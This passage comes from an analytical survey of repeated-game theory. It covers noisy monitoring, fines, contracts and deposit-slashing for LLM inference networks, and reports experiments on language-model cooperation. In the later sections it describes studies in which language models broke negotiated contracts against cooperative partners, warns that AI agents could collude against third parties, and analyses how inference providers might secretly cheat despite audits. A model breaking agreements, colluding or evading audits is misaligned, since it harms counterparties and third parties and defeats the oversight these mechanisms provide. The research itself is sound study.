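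Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's folk theorem generalizes this. Its main condition, pairwise full rank, applies to a table of signal probabilities. For two players, the table has one row for each action of player 1, holding player 2's action fixed, and one row for each action of player 2, holding player 1's fixed. Each row gives the probability of every signal. The number of linearly independent rows must equal the total number of actions minus one, which is the maximum because the prescribed profile appears twice. If each player has two actions, three rows must be independent, which requires at least three signals. The game with one good and one bad signal fails this condition because the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) for both players, so only two are independent.

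Wolitzky proves a version that assumes the condition holds for every pair of players at every efficient action profile, and that the set of feasible payoffs giving each player at least their minmax has a nonempty interior. Any payoff profile in that interior that is better for everyone than some stage-game equilibrium is then a PPE payoff once δ is high enough. In the partnership, the stage-game equilibrium gives both partners 0, so with richer signals, sufficiently patient partners can each get arbitrarily close to 2.

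The partners can't get exactly 2 each this way, because they can't transfer value from that point without loss. A period in which only one partner cooperates yields a total of 2 instead of 4. The proof therefore uses payoffs slightly inside the feasible set and surrounds them with a smooth region, such as a disc. At a point on the edge of the disc, the transfers run along the tangent and their size is proportional to 1−δ. The distance outside the disc grows with the square of the step, so a step of 0.01 along the tangent of a circle with radius 1 ends only about 0.00005 outside it.

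Today's payoff can be chosen to lie beyond the edge of the disc, so the continuation values must on average lie slightly inside it, by an amount also proportional to 1−δ. When δ is close enough to 1, this margin is larger than the distance by which the transfers would push the continuation values out of the disc. Every continuation value then stays in the disc, so the disc is self-generating.

### Patience against information

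The folk theorem lets δ approach 1 while the signals stay the same. Meeting more often also raises δ, but it shortens each period, so each signal usually carries less information.

Wolitzky explains the difference with an example based on work by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce. Suppose the bad signal is an accident, which occurs at a rate of 0.1 per year if both partners cooperate and 0.2 otherwise. With very short periods, the partners can still sustain joint cooperation if they discount the future at less than 10% per year, and the best payoff when they always act alike is again close to 1.

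Suppose instead that the good signal is a breakthrough, which arrives at a rate of 0.2 per year if both partners cooperate and 0.1 otherwise. When periods are short enough, partners who always act alike can't sustain any cooperation, whatever their discount rate. They would have to punish each other when no breakthrough arrives, but almost every period passes without one even if both cooperate.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a general limit on this trade-off. In any Nash equilibrium of a repeated game in which every signal is possible after every action profile, and for any way in which a player might change their actions,

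deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The deviation gain is the average stage-game gain from the change. Detectability measures how much the change shifts the signal probabilities:

χ² = Σ π(y|a) [ (π(y|a) − π(y|a′))/π(y|a) ]², summed over the signals y,

where a′ is the profile after the change. All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with later periods discounted, and the payoff variance is that of the player's stage payoffs.

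In the partnership, defecting from joint cooperation has a detectability of 0.01/0.9 + 0.01/0.1, or 1/9. When only one partner is supposed to cooperate, that partner's defection has a detectability of 3.06, which is why taking turns requires much less patience.

Suppose the partners both cooperate a fraction c of the time, weighted by discounting, and both defect otherwise. The gain from always defecting is c, its detectability is c/9, and the variance of a partner's payoff is 4c(1−c). The bound then becomes

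1−c ≥ (9/4)(1−δ)/δ.

With δ = 0.95, the bound implies that the partners must spend at least 12% of the time defecting, so neither can average more than 1.76. That is well above the true limit of 1 for pure-strategy PPE. The bound is loose here because it measures only how much information the signals contain, and it would apply even if a mediator collected the signals and privately advised the players. It doesn't account for the difficulty of telling the two partners' defections apart. But it also covers private signals and private strategies, where the recursive method fails.

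The proof begins with one period. A deviation is deterred only if it lowers the expected continuation value by at least (1−δ)/δ times the gain from deviating. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this loss is at most the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of the continuation value. So the continuation value must vary by at least a minimum amount in response to each period's signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up these variances over time and show that the total can't exceed what the variation in stage payoffs allows.

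Earlier bounds grew in proportion to 1/(1−δ), while this one grows only with its square root. In *Lecture 8* (2024), Wolitzky explains the difference using partners who review their signals in blocks. The longest useful block has about 1/(1−δ) periods, or 100 when δ = 0.99. The random variation in the number of bad signals in such a block is about the square root of its length, or around 10 here. A single defection therefore has only about a one-in-ten chance of changing the outcome of the review. A strategy could make one period's signal decisive, but signals in the other periods would then matter less.

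Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse for public monitoring with a separate, independent signal about each player. If detectability is large enough relative to 1−δ and no signal is too rare, almost all payoffs that are better for everyone than stage-game equilibria can be achieved in a PPE. For such signals, the ratio of detectability to 1−δ largely determines whether cooperation is possible.

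### Cooperation in the laboratory

Experimenters reproduce repeated games by ending each match at random, so the probability of another round serves as δ. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran a prisoner's dilemma at New York University with a continuation probability of 0.9. On average, participants earned 42.2 points each when both cooperated and 19.8 each when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 50.2 and the cooperator 11.8.

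Players in one group saw each other's actions. In the other two groups, each action produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other player. Average payoffs were the same in all three groups, and each participant was in only one. The researchers also estimated which strategies best explained the participants' choices. They call a strategy lenient if a single bad signal does not always lead to defection.

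| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share always defecting | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Estimated share playing grim trigger | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Estimated share playing lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

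The cooperation rates in the second and third rows come from the last four matches, by which point participants had experience. Noise did not reduce cooperation. Over all rounds, the rate was significantly higher under public monitoring than under perfect monitoring, and the rate under private monitoring did not differ significantly from either.

People punished differently once the signals were noisy. Grim trigger nearly disappeared, which makes sense, since Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that it captures only 37% of the gain from permanent cooperation with these payoffs and public signals. In the published article, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the efficiency lost to noise. Still, between a fifth and a third of participants appear to have defected throughout, as in the equilibrium that must exist because defection is dominant.

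An earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008) is closer to the two-signal partnership, because its single public signal did not show which player had defected. Payoffs fell as the noise increased. Subjects earned less than the theoretical maximum for equilibrium payoffs when there was little noise, but more than it when there was a lot.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether better evidence of defection helps sustain cooperation. Students in Konstanz played a prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.8 and a public signal about each player's action that was wrong 20% of the time. They could chat for two minutes before each match. In one treatment, the two signals were independent. In the other, they were always identical if both players had chosen the same action, so different signals proved that exactly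 one player had defected.

Partners who defect forever after a mismatch never punish each other by mistake while both cooperate, and this strategy is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.54. With independent signals, grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.81. Bao and colleagues conclude from this that no cooperative PPE exists in the independent treatment, although players there could have sustained some cooperation by taking turns.

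They expected more cooperation with correlated signals, but among the 136 participants whose data they analysed, cooperation rates were almost identical, at 78% with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. An estimated 40% of participants in the correlated treatment defected forever after a mismatch, while an estimated 76% in the independent treatment cooperated regardless of the signals. After cooperating and seeing a bad signal about the partner but a good one about themselves, participants cooperated again 33% of the time with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. Participants were less willing to overlook a defection when they had proof of it, and because some players did defect, the harsher punishment cancelled the benefit of better evidence.

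The chat may explain part of the high cooperation in both treatments. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) found that communication before a match led to very high cooperation at the start, which lasted when players could see each other's actions. With noisy signals, cooperation was stable only if players could talk before every round, according to the working version (Dvorak and Fehrler 2018).

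## Fines and contracts that make cooperation dominant

In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, the partners can deter defection only by threatening worse treatment later, so they have to be patient. An outside enforcer who fines them after a bad outcome changes the stage-game payoffs. If the fine is large enough, cooperation becomes the dominant action, and by the dominance result, cooperating after every history is a PPE for every δ.

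### Fining both partners

Keep the payoffs and the single signal from before, which is bad with probability 0.1 if both partners cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.9 if both do. Whenever it is bad, each partner pays a fine F. One partner's expected payoffs are now:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 − 0.1F | −1 − 0.2F |
| Defect | 3 − 0.2F | −0.9F |

Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 and raises the chance of paying the fine F by 0.1, so cooperating is better if F exceeds 10. Defecting against a defector also gains 1 but raises that chance by 0.7, so any fine above 1.43 makes cooperating better. Cooperation is dominant only if it is better in both cases, so F must exceed 10. With F = 11, for example, a player facing a cooperator gets 0.9 from cooperating and 0.8 from defecting, and a player facing a defector gets −3.2 from cooperating and −9.9 from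 defecting.

Even if nobody defects, false alarms occur in one period out of ten, so a fine above 10 costs each partner more than 1 per period on average and leaves less than 1 of the original 2. The loss is about the same as in the best pure-strategy PPE with equal payoffs, which gives each partner 1. With either fines or threats, a bad signal has to reduce a partner's payoff by about 10, measured in today's payoffs.

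The fine removes the need for patience because the partners pay it in the same period they act, so it works even at δ = 0. Without fines, no pure-strategy PPE has both partners cooperating in the same period if δ is below 10/11.

A fine that is too small can do harm. With F = 5, a partner gets 1.5 from cooperating and 2 from defecting if the other cooperates, but −2 from cooperating and −4.5 from defecting if the other defects. Each partner now does best by doing the opposite of the other, so cooperation isn't dominant, and permanent joint defection, the punishment in grim trigger, is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again if the enforcer agrees to stop fining the partners once the punishment begins. Grim trigger then works for any δ of at least 0.833 instead of 0.909, because the fine provides half of the deterrence.

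When partners pay fines, their loss need not be a loss to society, because somebody receives the money. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) puts the social cost of fines at "about zero, as befits a transfer payment". Prison, by contrast, hurts the prisoner and also costs others money. Punishment by joint defection resembles prison because each partner gives up 2 per period and nobody gains it.

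If F = 11, the enforcer could return the money by paying each partner 1.1 every period, whatever the signal. The partners then get 2 each on average, and their incentives don't change because the payment doesn't depend on what they do. But the enforcer pays out 2.2 every period and collects 22 in only one period out of ten, so it needs reserves.

The partners can't keep the fine within the partnership by paying it to each other, because whoever received the money would profit from bad signals. With a single signal, both partners have to lose more than 10 when it is bad, so more than 20 has to leave the partnership.

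### Separate signals and payments between partners

Suppose instead that each partner has their own independent signal, which is bad with probability 0.5 if that partner defected and 0.1 if they cooperated. Each partner pays a fine only when their own signal is bad. Defecting still gains 1, but it now adds 0.4 to the chance of paying the fine, whatever the other partner does, so any fine above 2.5 makes cooperation dominant.

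If an outsider keeps the money, a fine of 2.5 costs a cooperating partner 0.25 per period. If the fine goes to the other partner, this cost disappears. With F = 3, the payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0.2 |
| Defect | 1.8 | 0 |

When both cooperate, each pays 0.3 on average and receives 0.3, so each keeps 2. Cooperation is better by 0.2 in both columns, because defecting gains 1 but raises the expected fine by 1.2.

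The fine is lower because the new signals are more accurate. If they were bad with probability 0.2 after a defection, the fine would again have to exceed 10. But because each signal concerns only one partner, the partners could still pay the fine to each other and keep 2 each.

Separate signals also let the partners transfer continuation value, but these transfers can only get them close to 2, whereas money can change hands without any loss.

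### How large the fine has to be

The same comparison works for any game and any signal that triggers a fine. Action a_i* is strictly dominant for player i if, for every other action a_i and everything the others might do,

F × [π(bad|a_i, a_−i) − π(bad|a_i*, a_−i)] > u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(a_i*, a_−i).

The fine times the increase in the probability of detection must exceed the gain from deviating.

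Becker's theory of deterrence uses a simpler version. A person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of their time and resources. For someone who cares only about average payoffs, an offence that gains g is not worth committing if pf > g, where p is the probability of conviction and f is the fine. People who obey the law are never fined in this version, so all of p counts toward deterrence.

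Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey article, add mistakes. If the authorities wrongly acquit a guilty person with probability ε_A and wrongly convict an innocent one with probability ε_C, an offence does not pay when

p (1 − ε_A − ε_C) f > g.

With the separate signals, the enforcer examines both partners in every period, so p = 1, ε_A = 0.5 and ε_C = 0.1. The factor is 0.4, as above. Reducing either error rate by 0.1 would lower the necessary fine from 2.5 to 2. False convictions weaken deterrence because a person who may be fined even without offending has less to lose by offending.

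Fines also discourage people from taking part, as Polinsky and Shavell note. A partner who could earn 1.5 elsewhere would leave a partnership with the joint fine, where cooperating yields less than 1. The same partner would stay if the fines were based on separate signals and went to the other partner.

Becker's analysis also explains the appeal of large fines and rare inspections. If people care only about their average payoff, an enforcer can check less often, raise the fine in proportion and save money without weakening deterrence. In the partnership, if the enforcer checked the separate signals in a random tenth of periods, the fine would have to exceed 25. But this scheme would hurt people who dislike risk, including those who cooperate, because false alarms would expose them to the fine too. A cooperating partner would be fined about once in a hundred periods, and each fine would exceed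 the payoff from twelve periods of cooperation.

Large fines can also lead to excessive precautions. Suppose a partner could pay 0.4 per period for record-keeping that eliminates false alarms. With a fine of 3, this saves only 0.3 in expected fines, but with a fine of 5 it saves 0.5, and ordinary cooperation is no longer dominant. The fine therefore has to be between 2.5 and 4.

In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, Qazi (2026) derives a condition of this kind for networks in which independent providers use their own equipment to supply services such as data storage. Each provider locks up a deposit. If a provider fails an audit, the network's software takes part of the deposit and moves the provider to a tier with lower rewards. Qazi divides the gain from each way of cheating by how much it raises the probability of failing an audit, and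 calls the largest result the deterrence ratio. Honest service is in the provider's interest after every history if the immediate penalty plus the discounted loss of future rewards is at least this ratio.

For joint cooperation in the original partnership, the deterrence ratio is 10. A fine and a threat of future punishment are substitutes, and only their sum has to reach 10, so a fine of 5 lowered the patience needed for grim trigger. Qazi shows that no penalty based on a pass-or-fail audit, however large, can deter a profitable way of cheating that does not raise the probability of failing.

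### A contract that pays for compliance

The players can also agree on the payments themselves. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, describe a contract for any number of players n. The contract names a cooperative action for each player. Anyone who takes it collects an amount M from every other player, so player i's payoff becomes

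v_i = u_i + M(n−1) if i complies − M × (number of other players who comply).

The last term doesn't depend on i's action, so it cancels when i compares actions. Player i receives M(n−1) for complying and nothing otherwise. If M(n−1) exceeds any gain i could get by deviating in the original game, complying is strictly dominant.

When everyone complies, each player pays M to each of the n−1 others and collects M from each of them. The payments cancel, so everyone gets the payoff that cooperation gives in the original game. The promised payments can therefore be very large without costing anyone anything, as long as nobody deviates.

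In the partnership, with no noise in what the contract depends on, any M above 1 is enough. With M = 2, the payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 |

For any number of players, this contract produces the same payoffs as a fine that makes each defector pay M to every other player. Detection is certain, so defecting raises the probability of detection by 1, and the general condition requires only that M(n−1) exceed the gain from defecting.

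A larger M widens the dominance margin but also increases the loss from a mistake. With M = 20, a partner who accidentally defects against a cooperator gets −17 instead of 2, and the cooperator gets 19.

CoopEval includes a stage in which players propose contracts, vote on them and decide whether to sign the winner, which takes effect only if everyone signs. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if all players prefer some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, a subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts gives them that outcome's payoffs. The proof works backward from the point where the contract is in force and everyone complies because complying is dominant. Signing therefore leads to the better outcome, so players have reason to vote for the contract and to propose it. The theorem also covers repetition, but only if the probability of another round is high enough.

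However, signing is not a dominant action, because one player's signature changes nothing if the others refuse. Everyone rejecting the contract and defecting therefore remains an equilibrium. Agreement by all the players also matters because cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fails if each player can commit to side payments alone, a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

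### Language models under contracts and repetition

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models reach these cooperative outcomes. They used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In a three-player public goods game, contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and the player who names the lower number earns a bonus at the other's expense. In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

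In the repeated games, the same players had a stated 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the results of the last three rounds. In the contract games, they played once, after proposing, voting on and signing contracts. Every combination of models played each game three times. Including the other mechanisms, the study covered more than 50,000 decisions.

The main measure is the average payoff, on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. It is therefore not a cooperation rate, although the two are closely related. Converting the average payoffs for each game to this scale gives:

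| | No mechanism | Repetition | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| All four games | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts did better than repetition overall, but most of the difference came from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. The gap was small in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better in the trust game.

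Tewolde and colleagues prove that a continuation probability of 0.8 is more than enough to sustain cooperation in all four games, so impatience can't explain the weaker results under repetition. The models still had to find a cooperative strategy and predict that the others would follow one. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Under a well-designed contract, a player that has signed doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

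The contracts were not always well designed. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperation at least weakly dominant, meaning never worse than another action and sometimes better. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% did. In the trust game, 83% of Claude's proposals did, compared with only 50% to 67% of the other models' proposals, which may explain why contracts did worse there. The trust game also requires larger payments. The second player gains 10 by keeping the returns, so the contract has to transfer more than 10, compared with 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

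Contracts also shifted payoffs between the models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would give, while Claude averaged 0.56. The transfers cancel only if everyone complies, and the experiment did not require proposals to follow the theorem's design.

In a simulated population where models that earn more become more common, the average after 1,000 steps was 0.999 under contracts and 0.992 under repetition, but fell to 0.021 with no mechanism. So the advantage of contracts over repetition depended largely on the presence of models that played badly.

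In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later account for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that contracts may do well because they are easy to understand. A contract states how the payoffs have changed, while a player who sees only a history has to work out what it implies. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately. Tewolde also warns that the study compared particular implementations, and that the procedure for proposing and voting on contracts may explain part of their success. Players in the repeated game had no comparable chance to agree on a strategy before they started.

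### What the enforcer has to see and do

In CoopEval, software saw every action and adjusted the points automatically. Outside an experiment, somebody has to observe what happened and make people pay.

A contract is much weaker if nobody enforces it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract as customer and supplier, then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production without any enforcement. Depending on the model and setting, the models defected against cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, and making the contracts easier to fulfil did not stop them. When the prompts told them not to defect or described institutional incentives against it, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned considerably less.

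Supporters of contracts can reply that code or courts can enforce them. In a perfect public equilibrium, the players must be willing to carry out every punishment, which rules out many threats. Qazi points out that a program on a blockchain avoids this problem by taking the deposit automatically after a failed audit, so no one has to find it worthwhile to impose the penalty.

But a program acts on the reports it receives, and Qazi's results assume that these are truthful. Qazi also measures detection after the provider has done everything possible to fool the audit. If a defecting partner could reduce the chance of a bad signal from 0.5 to 0.2 at no cost, the necessary fine would rise from 2.5 to 10. If the partner could reduce it to 0.1, no fine would work. Qazi notes that providers who faked their locations or traded with themselves have carried out substantial attacks on Filecoin, a storage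 network that takes providers' deposits when they fail storage checks, and Helium, a wireless network whose members verify one another's coverage.

Whoever produces the signal may also have a reason to distort it. An enforcer who keeps the joint fine of 11 from each partner earns 22 from every false alarm. If the partners pay each other, each gains from making the other look guilty. With a fine of 3, a partner earns more from one fabricated bad signal than from a whole period of cooperation. The transfers are harmless only if neither partner can influence the signal about the other.

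Courts can examine evidence that a program cannot interpret, and the people involved often supply it. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that private suits enforce most contracts because victims usually know who harmed them. But in a partnership with a single joint signal, a partner who cooperated and saw a bad result does not know whether the other defected or both were unlucky, so may have little evidence to bring to court. Courts also cost money and make mistakes, and under the deterrence condition, mistakes raise the necessary fine.

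Some agreements should not have an enforcer. If two firms restrict output to keep prices high, a contract that makes cooperation dominant is a price-fixing agreement, which courts generally refuse to enforce. Cartels therefore have to rely on the threats that Green and Porter studied. Tewolde similarly warns that artificial agents might use these mechanisms to collude against third parties, and argues that evaluations should examine whom cooperation harms.

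The dominance result also requires the fine to stay large enough in every period. A defector may have no money left for a court to collect, and software can take only what a player has deposited. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) proposes taking a larger share of the deposit after suspicious histories, because a fixed share yields a smaller penalty each time the deposit shrinks.

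## A deposit that shrinks with each penalty

When each penalty takes a share of the remaining deposit, cooperation can be dominant at first and stop being dominant later. The dominance result then no longer applies.

In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen study such penalties in networks where independent providers run large language models for paying customers. A provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model. To deter this, the network holds a deposit from each provider, repeats some of the computations, and takes part of the deposit if the results don't match. The deposits often consist of cryptocurrency that already secures a blockchain and that its owners pledge again, a practice called restaking.

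Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe one of these systems. Its software gives exactly the same output whenever the same model answers the same request on the same type of chip, so verifiers can check an answer by repeating the computation. Alves and colleagues argue that cheating does not pay if

(1−π)G − πF < 0,

where π is the probability of a challenge, G is the most a provider can gain by cheating, and F is the penalty. With π = 0.1 and G = 1, the penalty has to exceed 9. The inequality weighs a single act of cheating and ignores its effect on later penalties.

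### How one penalty changes the game

In the model of Shang and colleagues, a provider earns a reward r in every period and can save Δ by cheating. The network audits with probability c. An audit always detects cheating and never accuses an honest provider. A provider caught cheating keeps the reward but loses a share α of the remaining deposit S. The network follows fixed rules, so the provider is the only player, and honesty passes the one-period test if

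cαS ≥ Δ.

With Δ = 1, c = 0.1, α = 0.5 and a deposit of 24, the expected penalty for cheating is 0.1 × 0.5 × 24 = 1.2. This exceeds the saving of 1, so honesty is strictly dominant. After one penalty, the deposit falls to 12 and the expected penalty to 0.6, so cheating becomes dominant.

| Penalties so far | Deposit | Expected penalty | Gain from cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
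| 1 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The remaining deposit is a payoff-relevant state, meaning that past actions change it and it affects later payoffs. The game is therefore not strictly a repeated game, because the players don't face the same decision every period. But anyone can work out the deposit from the public record of audits, so public strategies and PPE still make sense.

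The one-shot deviation principle still applies, because its proof works even if the payoffs change with the history. But the test has to cover every deposit that can arise after some history.

### What constant cheating earns

Suppose the provider cheats in every period. On average, a fraction cα of the deposit disappears each time, so after t periods the expected deposit is S(1−cα)^t. Compared with honesty, the expected gain in that period is

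Δ − cαS(1−cα)^t.

In the example this is 1 − 1.2 × 0.95^t, which is negative for the first four periods and positive from the fifth onward. The discounted total is

Δ/(1−δ) − cαS/(1 − δ(1−cα)).

With δ = 0.95, the gain is 20 − 12.3, or about 7.7. This total omits the factor (1−δ) used in earlier sections. On the scale of one period's payoff, the gain is 0.38.

Constant cheating does not pay if the total is zero or less, which means

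cαS ≥ Δ (1 + δcα/(1−δ)).

Shang and colleagues derive this condition. It is stricter than the one-period test, and the required deposit grows without limit as δ approaches 1. In the example, the condition is 1.2 ≥ 1 + 0.05δ/(1−δ), which holds only if δ is at most 0.8. At δ = 0.95, the deposit would have to be 39 instead of 24.

Patience made cooperation possible in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, but here it has the opposite effect. A patient provider accepts small losses from cheating while the deposit is full, because the penalties shrink the deposit and make later cheating cheaper.

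The provider's best strategy is either constant honesty or constant cheating. Once the deposit has fallen to 12, cheating raises today's payoff and can only make later penalties smaller, so the provider should cheat from then on. Before the first penalty, the provider faces the same decision every period, so if cheating is worthwhile now, it will still be worthwhile in the next period. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when δ is at most 0.8.

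### Why checking the equilibrium path misleads

Honesty is not a PPE at any δ. An honest provider never pays a penalty, so returning to honesty is worth r/(1−δ) whatever the deposit. The future therefore cancels out of the one-shot comparison, and the gain from cheating once at history h, as a plain total, is

Δ − cαS(h),

where S(h) is the deposit at that history. This is −0.2 with a full deposit and 0.4 after one penalty. The discount factor does not appear, so the test fails after a penalty even for a provider who cares only about today.

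A provider who follows the honest strategy always has the full deposit, so someone who checked only the equilibrium path would find that every one-shot deviation loses 0.2 and would approve the strategy at every δ.

| Discount factor | One-shot test on the path | Nash equilibrium | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | Passes | Yes | No |
| Above 0.8 | Passes | No | No |

The on-path test does not capture the benefit of a smaller deposit because only a provider who cheats again benefits, and a one-shot deviation is followed by a return to honesty. The identity behind the one-shot principle includes this benefit at the later histories. With δ = 0.95, constant cheating loses an expected 1.4 before the first penalty and gains 9.1 afterwards, for a net gain of 7.7.

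Shang and colleagues define security to mean that honesty is optimal after every history. But they also cite the one-shot principle to claim that it "suffices to analyze public behavioral deviations on the equilibrium path". The principle does not justify this restriction. Their condition assumes a full deposit at the start, so it is necessary for a PPE but not sufficient.

No initial deposit is large enough if the network takes only part of it with each penalty and lets the provider stay. A deposit of 1,000 falls to 15.6 after six penalties, below the 20 needed to pass the one-period test in the example.

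If audits are perfect, this hardly matters when δ is below 0.8, because an honest provider never reaches those histories. But an audit can fail an honest provider, since different chips can produce slightly different numbers from the same computation. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore accepts differences up to a tolerance, though it will sometimes penalise honest providers if the tolerance is too tight. Even in EigenAI, Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory caused mismatches during testing until they switched on error correction.

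If an honest provider can lose half of its deposit by accident, a penalty can occur even when nobody cheats. The provider does better by planning to cheat from that point on, so honesty is not even a Nash equilibrium for any δ above 0.

Expelling providers whose deposits fall too low can solve the problem, but only if the minimum deposit is high enough. Shang and colleagues consider minimums between 1% and 10% of the initial deposit and find that they make little difference. With the audit rates and penalties they consider realistic, a provider that always cheats would be expelled only after 9 to 44 penalties, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 periods. In the example, however, a minimum of 20 would expel the provider after the first penalty. No active provider would then have a deposit small enough to make cheating profitable, and honesty would be a PPE at every δ as long as the provider wanted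 to stay.

Taking the whole deposit at the first offence and ending the relationship works for the same reason. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the three most damaging ways of cheating earned 84% to 87% less than honesty under this rule. They reject it because an honest provider would lose everything after a single false alarm. That objection is weaker when audits are exact, and Alves and colleagues report identical outputs in all 10,000 runs on the same type of chip.

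### Estimates for existing networks

Shang and colleagues estimate that, when δ is 0.95, constant cheating would raise a provider's earnings by 5.4% to 8.2% in EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% in VeriLLM, and 1.5% to 2.5% in Sertn. They conclude that all three networks pass the one-period test but fail once the game is repeated.

These estimates do not follow from their own formula. If a deposit only just passes the one-period test, constant cheating raises earnings by the fraction

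(Δ/r) × δcα/(1−δ+δcα).

For Sertn, the assumptions are an audit probability of 0.5%, a penalty of 10% of the deposit, and a saving from cheating of 15% to 25% of the reward. With these values, the formula gives 0.14% to 0.24%, about a tenth of the published estimate. For EigenAI, with an audit probability of 1% and a penalty of 20% of the deposit, the formula gives at most 1.5%, even if cheating saves 40% of the reward.

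The deposits also appear to be much larger than the minimum needed to deter constant cheating. With the EigenAI figures, a saving of 25% and δ = 0.95, that minimum is about 130 times the reward per period. Shang and colleagues put actual deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward. A provider starting with 1,000 times the reward would lose heavily by cheating constantly, and cheating for one period would become profitable only after ten penalties. Honesty still fails the test for a PPE, but it fails at histories that are very unlikely to occur.

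The inputs are uncertain as well. Alves and colleagues give no figures for penalty size or audit frequency, leaving both to the network's governance process. Shang and colleagues estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave each day, which would imply a daily δ between about 0.985 and 0.995, higher than the 0.92 to 0.98 they use. More patience makes cheating more attractive, but even at δ = 0.995 the required deposit is only about 175 times the reward.

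### A remedy that still takes a share

To restore the incentive to be honest, Shang and colleagues propose three changes:

1. The network keeps a public suspicion score for each provider and audits more often when the score is high.
2. It takes a larger share of the deposit from providers who seem likely to be cheats, and the largest share from anyone it has already caught.
3. It can still take penalties from the deposit for a fixed period after a provider asks to withdraw it. VeriLLM also has a waiting period, so that Wang and colleagues can settle pending disputes before a node gets its money back.

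The suspicion score has some empirical support. Shang and colleagues replaced answers from models in the Qwen2.5 family with answers from cheaper versions. In all nine pairs of models they tested, the warning signal rose with the share of replaced answers. They used templated prompts, so ordinary customer requests might give a different result.

In simulations with δ = 0.95, a provider that cheated at the most profitable constant rate earned 6.2% more than an honest one under the new rules, compared with 9.4% and 13.6% more under two rules that always took the same share. Shang and colleagues deliberately set the initial penalties low in this test. When they raised the initial share from 10% to 30%, this provider no longer gained anything by cheating.

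The remedy makes cheating less profitable, but it doesn't make honesty a PPE, because each penalty is still a share of what remains. With the paper's suggested settings, the minimum deposit at δ = 0.95 is about 120 times one period's reward. The first penalty takes just over a fifth of the deposit and the next two each take half of what remains, which leaves about 24 times the reward. If the provider then behaves well until the suspicion score fades, the audit probability returns to about 1%. Cheating once then saves 0.25 of a period's reward, while the expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 × 24, or 0.12 of a period's reward.

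The main theorem nevertheless states that honesty is secure against any constant rate of cheating above a chosen minimum, provided δ exceeds a threshold. Shang and colleagues begin the proof by citing the one-shot deviation principle, then compare honesty with cheating at the same rate in every period. This is not a one-shot test, because the cheating provider never returns to the honest strategy. The comparison also leaves out providers who cheat only when their suspicion score is low or their deposit is small. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the general case is open.

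A direct one-shot check shows a more basic problem. With a deposit of 0.30 times the reward and a saving of 0.25, the calculated threshold is about 0.93. But the network can take at most half of the deposit at once, or 0.15, so cheating for one period gains at least 0.10, even if an audit is certain and however patient the provider is. The proof makes up the difference with penalties that could follow during the withdrawal period, but a provider who cheats once and is then honest faces no further penalties.

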